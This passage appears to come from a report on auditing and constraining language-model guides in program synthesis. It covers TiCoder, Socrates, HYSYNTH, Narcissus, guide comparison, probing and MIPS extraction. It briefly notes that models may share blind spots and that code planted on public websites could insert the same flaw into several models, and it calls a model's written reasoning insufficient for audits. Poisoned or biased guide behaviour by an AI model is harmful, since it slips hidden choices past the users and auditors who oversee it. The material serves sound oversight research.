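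Schema's program shows what the agent expects each action to do, but not which action it will take next, because the language model still chooses the targets, experiments and revisions. The check at each step tests whether the prediction was right but not whether the action was allowed, so a harmful plan that goes as predicted would run to the end.

*TESS* (2026) uses a more limited program to plan tasks for agents that handle objects. A language model writes one Python function for each type of action, and each function updates a description of the surroundings. Since there are many objects but few types of action, a person could review all the functions once and reuse that review for many plans. The review would not cover which plans the agent considers.

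It is uncertain whether future agents will need such programs to perform well. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents on the same 25 public games. All could run code, but only some had to maintain a program that simulated the game. With GPT-5.5, this requirement alone lowered the score from 58.9% to 51.2% at one effort setting and from 72.5% to 69.7% at the other. When agents were also prompted to simplify the program and given software to replay the history, the scores rose to 65.6% and 74.8%, the best in each setting.

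With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, an agent that only had to keep written notes completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov ran each configuration of the main study only once per game, and Sol came out after the games were public, so the results may not carry over to new games. If they do, developers of stronger agents will have little performance reason to keep a readable simulation, and may keep one only if they value being able to inspect and test it.

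## Ways to limit or expose the guide's choices

In the list task, the system can ask the user one question instead of letting the guide choose. If it asks what the program should return for [5, 9], the user will answer 9, 5 or 2, and each answer leaves only one program. Asking about [9, 5] is less useful because MAXIMUM and HEAD both return 9.

### Asking the user

A *distinguishing question* asks about an input on which the fitting programs disagree. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a system that asks such questions about code from a language model. It works as follows:

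1. The model writes several versions of a function and several tests, each giving an input and an expected output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every version. If a versions pass a test and b fail it, the test scores min(a, b) / max(a, b), so the best test splits the versions in half.
3. The user sees the best test and says whether it is right, wrong or outside what the function has to handle.
4. TiCoder discards the versions that conflict with the answer and picks the next test.

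In one example, a user wants a function that detects lowercase letters joined with an underscore. Some versions of the function accept "aa_bb_cc" and others reject it. If the user wants exactly two groups of letters, they answer that the function should reject it, which removes the versions that accept it before anyone has to read them.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with four language models on two sets of Python problems. A simulated user answered TiCoder's questions according to a reference solution. Within five questions, the share of problems whose first suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. They also ran a study with 15 programmers. According to the summary in *Intent Formalization* (2026), participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported less mental effort.

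*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the most useful question is hard in general. Their practical method is to ask the question whose answer the system is least able to predict. If the three list programs are equally likely, the answer for [5, 9] gives 1.6 bits of information, compared with 0.9 for [9, 5].

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur every face except her own in her photo collection, and she provides one edited photo. A program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling also fits that photo, as does one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. The paper's tool, Socrates, looks for a condition under which many of the candidate programs give different results. It then describes an imaginary photo that meets the condition,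 with Alice, a smiling person with dark hair and an unsmiling blonde person, and has her choose which faces should stay clear. Each question has at most four answers, which divide the candidates into groups of similar size, so any answer eliminates many of them.

The researchers tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, structured data files or photos. On average, each task started with about 390 candidate programs that fitted two examples. Socrates found the right program every time, while earlier methods found it in 76% to 86% of tasks. The earlier methods requested the correct output for inputs from a fixed set and stopped when the remaining programs gave the same outputs on that set, even if they differed on other inputs.

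The perfect score depends on a simulated user who never makes mistakes. Barnaby and colleagues also asked 18 computer science students to answer both kinds of question.

| Task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, giving the output | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, giving the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
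| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

Multiple choice is clearly better, but one wrong answer is still enough to eliminate the right program, and later questions can't restore it. If mistakes are independent, someone who is right 88.5% of the time answers five questions in a row correctly only 54% of the time. Someone who is right 64.1% of the time does so only 11% of the time.

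The researchers also made sure that the right program was among the candidates, but a guide may not have proposed it. If the system has found only HEAD and MAXIMUM, its question about [5, 9] might offer just 5 and 9 as answers. A user who wants the list's length needs a way to answer "neither", which would at least reveal that a program is missing. But if all the candidates have the same flaw, they agree on the inputs that trigger it, so no disagreement prompts the system to ask about those inputs.

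Neural networks can also influence the questions. In TiCoder, a language model writes the tests as well as the programs. Socrates works out its questions in formal logic, but GPT-4o translates them into English, and nothing verifies the translation. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the questions use a small, well-defined vocabulary. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes a system that prefers questions promoting higher-ranked programs. If no question looks useful, the system accepts the top-ranked program without asking. A neural network that supplied the ranking would affect both decisions.

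Questions work best when there are few candidates. In the example with ten yes-or-no facts, 2^924 behaviours fit the tests. For any yes-or-no question, at least one of the two answers leaves half or more of them, so the user may have to answer 924 questions, one for each kind of applicant that the tests did not cover.

### Choosing by a fixed rule

Instead of asking the user, a system can apply a rule that ignores the guide, such as returning the shortest program that fits the specification and breaking ties alphabetically. Applying the rule takes almost no computation, but the system still has to rule out every shorter program, including those the guide never proposed.

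The guide can reduce this work by quickly finding a program that fits, since an exhaustive search then only has to cover programs up to that length. At a million checks per second, DeepCoder's roughly 2 million three-call programs take about two seconds, and its 10^10 five-call programs take almost three hours. At the same growth rate, six calls would take about eight days and seven calls more than a year. A system that skips this search returns the shortest program it has found. If its guide never proposes HEAD, it would return MAXIMUM, and the neutral rule would hide the guide's influence.

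Which program is shortest also depends on the language. If DeepCoder's language had a LENGTH function, computing the length would not need the extra argument in COUNT (>0), and all three programs would be equally short. If it lacked MAXIMUM, finding the largest element would take two calls, one to sort the list and one to take its last element.

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect program length. If an interpreter for language B, written in language A, is c symbols long, then the shortest program for any behaviour is at most c symbols longer in A than in B, because a programmer can put the interpreter in front of the B program. For very long programs, c may be a small fraction of the total. But an interpreter can easily have thousands of symbols, so the theorem doesn't help decide between programs of one or two calls.

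Some systems rank programs by the total weight of their functions instead of by length. If a language model sets the weights, the guide indirectly chooses which fitting program has the lowest total. DreamCoder has a similar problem, because its network influences which functions enter the library. A rule for choosing programs is independent of the guide only if people set the language and the weights without the guide's help.

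Such a rule may still select the wrong program, and it doesn't use anything the guide has learned about what users usually want. But it selects the same program for every customer who gives the same specification, so one company can't get MAXIMUM while another gets HEAD.

### Replacing the guide with a readable grammar

Some researchers keep part of what the guide has learned but put it in a form that people can read. Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, do this with a *probabilistic grammar*, a list of the language's rules with a probability for each. For every task, their system samples 100 programs from a language model and counts how often each rule appears. For a choice among n rules, the probability of rule R is

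p(R) = (count(R) + α) / (total count + αn),

where α is usually 1 and keeps every probability above zero. A conventional search then tries programs in order of cost, where each use of a rule adds −log p(R), rounded up. The language model takes no part in the search.

Suppose the guide from the sampling example generates 100 programs for the list task, and the nine failing programs all sum the list. DeepCoder's language has seven functions that turn a list into a number, so n = 7.

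| Function | Times sampled | Probability in the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MAXIMUM | 60 | 57.0% |
| HEAD | 30 | 29.0% |
| SUM | 9 | 9.3% |
| COUNT | 1 | 1.9% |
| LAST, MINIMUM and ACCESS | 0 | 0.9% each |

This table shows that the search will favour MAXIMUM, and a reader can change the numbers before the search starts. The table doesn't show why the model wrote MAXIMUM 60 times. The next task will have a different table, which nobody can predict from this one.

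Barke and colleagues tested the method on 299 tasks involving visual puzzles, text or arrays of numbers. With samples from GPT-4o, it solved 58% of them, compared with 40% for the same search without guidance and 2% for GPT-4o's own programs. The readable copy did better than GPT-4o itself because a search can combine the right functions even if the model never combines them. Ten samples per task worked nearly as well as 100.

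Barke and colleagues found that none of GPT-4o's programs for the 70 text tasks was correct, but Hinnerichs and colleagues, who reused the same samples, put its success rate at 31%. The two teams must have processed or counted the programs differently, so the gap between the model and its approximation may be smaller than it appears in HYSYNTH's results.

This kind of grammar loses information about where each function belongs. If the model always ends its programs by adding a full stop, the grammar records only that adding a full stop is common. Hinnerichs and colleagues compared such grammars with their system Narcissus, which also uses the context of each step. The table shows the share of tasks each solved. For the plain grammar, it gives the better result from two searches.

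| Method | Bit manipulation, 587 tasks | ARC puzzles, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's own programs | 1% | 13% |
| Search without guidance | 51% | 4% |
| Search with a plain grammar | 17% | 12% |
| Narcissus | 60% | 40% |

On the bit-manipulation tasks, the plain grammar did much worse than no guide. The model's few sample programs lacked rules that the solutions needed, and the grammar gave those rules probabilities that were above zero but so low that the search ran out of time before using them. Narcissus avoids this by giving every possible step a larger minimum score. Its guidance is harder to read than a single table, but people can still look up which sample programs supported a step.

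*Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) applies a similar idea to array programs, using a language model's proposals to learn a probabilistic grammar of program templates.

The kind of search used with these grammars can hide alternatives. HYSYNTH builds large programs from smaller expressions. To save time, it discards any expression that gives the same outputs on the example inputs as one it has already stored. Suppose a user wants twice the largest element and gives the examples [3, 1, 2] → 6 and [4, 2, 1, 3] → 8. If the grammar ranks HEAD ahead of MAXIMUM, the search stores HEAD first and discards MAXIMUM, because both return 3 and 4. It can then build a program that doubles the first element, but not one that doubles the largest, however long it runs. If the user added the example [5, 9] → 18, the search would keep both expressions, because HEAD returns 5 and MAXIMUM returns 9.

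### Comparing guides

If two guides return programs that behave differently, at least one of them has made a choice that the specification did not settle. The system can look for an input on which the programs differ and ask the user what the output should be. For the program with ten yes-or-no facts, it could instantly compare the two versions on all 1,024 kinds of applicant. Larger programs require a search for disagreements, which may miss rare ones.

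Running the same guide twice reveals some ambiguity. With the guide from the sampling example, two independent draws from the fitting programs behave differently 46% of the time. But if the user wanted the length, two draws that behave alike would almost always both be wrong. A second guide helps more if it favors different programs.

The benefit depends on whether the guides fail independently. Suppose each of two guides returns a harmful program with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The probability that both do so on the same task is

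p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 5%, the probability of a joint failure is 0.25% if the failures are independent. With a moderate correlation (ρ = 0.5), it is 2.6%, about ten times as high. The comparison can still detect the problem if the two harmful programs behave differently on a tested input.

Earlier experiments suggest that language models' failures are far from independent. When Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models the same Dafny tasks, the best model solved 68% and the nine combined solved 82%. The other eight together therefore solved only 44% of the tasks that the best one failed. If the failures had been independent, those eight would have averaged only about a 7% success rate, which is hard to believe when the best reached 68%. Part of the correlation must come from some tasks being hard for every model. The experiment counted failures to find a verified program, so it doesn't directly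 measure how often models make the same hidden mistake.

Models can also share preferences. None of the eight models that Twist and colleagues tested used Rust for any of the five projects, so comparing those models would not have revealed that Rust was missing. Comparison worked better for Catal and colleagues, who used three models without ties to a cloud company to measure how strongly other models favoured their makers' services. The four models in Rabbi and colleagues' experiment often favoured different racial groups, so comparing their programs could also expose those preferences.

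Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, warn that a critic from the same model family may share the blind spots of the model it checks. They present this as an open question and give no measurements. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, since their developers train them on much of the same public code. Someone who controls one company's model cannot make another's insert the same flaw, but misleading code planted on public websites might affect both.

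### Looking inside the guide

Comparing guides can show that they have different preferences without showing why. Interpretability researchers look for the cause inside the network. In *probing*, a common technique, they record a network's internal values while it processes many tasks, then train a simple model to predict some property of the task from those values. If the predictions are accurate, the values contain information about that property.

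Chacón Sartori and colleagues' tutorial covers systems in which a language model proposes or modifies candidates during a search. They report that researchers have used probing to recover the structure of optimisation problems from language models' representations. It remains unknown whether these representations affect what a model generates.

This difference matters for an audit because a guide can contain information without using it. In the list task, a probe might detect from the guide's internal values that the examples are consistent with "largest element", but the guide could still be proposing MAXIMUM only because the function is common in its training data. To test whether the guide uses the information, researchers would have to change the relevant internal values and see whether the probability of MAXIMUM falls. The tutorial mentions tools for this kind of intervention, but describes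 their usefulness for studying the heuristics and programs that these searches produce as an open question.

Auditors can run a simpler experiment on the prompt. If it contains the customer's name, they can generate many programs with and without the name and compare how often each program appears. A large difference would show that the name affects the guide's choice. Chacón Sartori and colleagues recommend similar tests that remove earlier failures or written reflections from the prompt. Such tests can show that part of a prompt matters, but not how the model uses it, and they cover only the parts that someone thinks to remove. The model's written reasoning can suggest what to test, but it can't replace the tests.

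The results also apply only to the model the researchers tested, so auditors would have to repeat the experiments whenever the provider updated the model or changed its default settings.

If interpretability succeeded, it could find things that the other methods miss. For example, someone who understood how a guide uses a customer's region could discover a rule that gives one region worse programs, without collecting hundreds of programs from each region. Probing alone can't do this, because it locates information in the guide but doesn't show how the guide uses it.

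### Extracting a program from a network

Michaud and colleagues' method of turning a trained network into Python code, called MIPS, avoids the need to interpret a guide. It has four steps:

1. It trains recurrent networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that makes no mistakes on the test data.
2. It simplifies the network's weights while trying to preserve its accuracy.
3. It groups the network's internal states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
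4. It tabulates how the state and the input determine the next state, and searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table.

When the task was to add two binary numbers, the internal states formed four clusters, which represented the output bit and the carry bit. The resulting program was a ripple-carry adder, which adds one column at a time and carries a 1 when necessary, as people do on paper. The researchers used Dafny to prove that it correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those outside the test data.

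Code extracted from a network can be hard to understand. When the task was to sum the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without simplification extracted a program that started with values such as 198 and 483 and updated them with formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. People can read both programs, but the second is much easier to explain.

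MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 with three attempts at each, and at least one of them solved 43. The tasks that only GPT-4 Turbo solved include finding the largest number seen so far, which is close to MAXIMUM in the list task. Michaud and colleagues had removed tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS's 32 successes are out of tasks where training had already succeeded. Some extractions failed because the internal states were too noisy to label correctly, and others because the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states.

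When several Boolean formulas reproduce a table, MIPS returns the shortest. It also tries every way of assigning bit patterns to the clusters (24 ways for four clusters) and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. People can inspect these fixed rules, and no second network influences the choice.

Even with MIPS, the training data can fit more than one rule. A network trained only on the two examples in the list task could learn to return the first element, the largest element or something else, depending partly on its random starting weights. Extraction would at least let people see which rule the network had learned. Michaud and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity by training on many examples and testing on batches of 65,536.

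The method is far from extracting the rules of a language model used as a guide. The largest network the researchers needed had an internal state of only 81 numbers, and for 16 of the tasks a single number was enough. For future work, the researchers list much larger networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.
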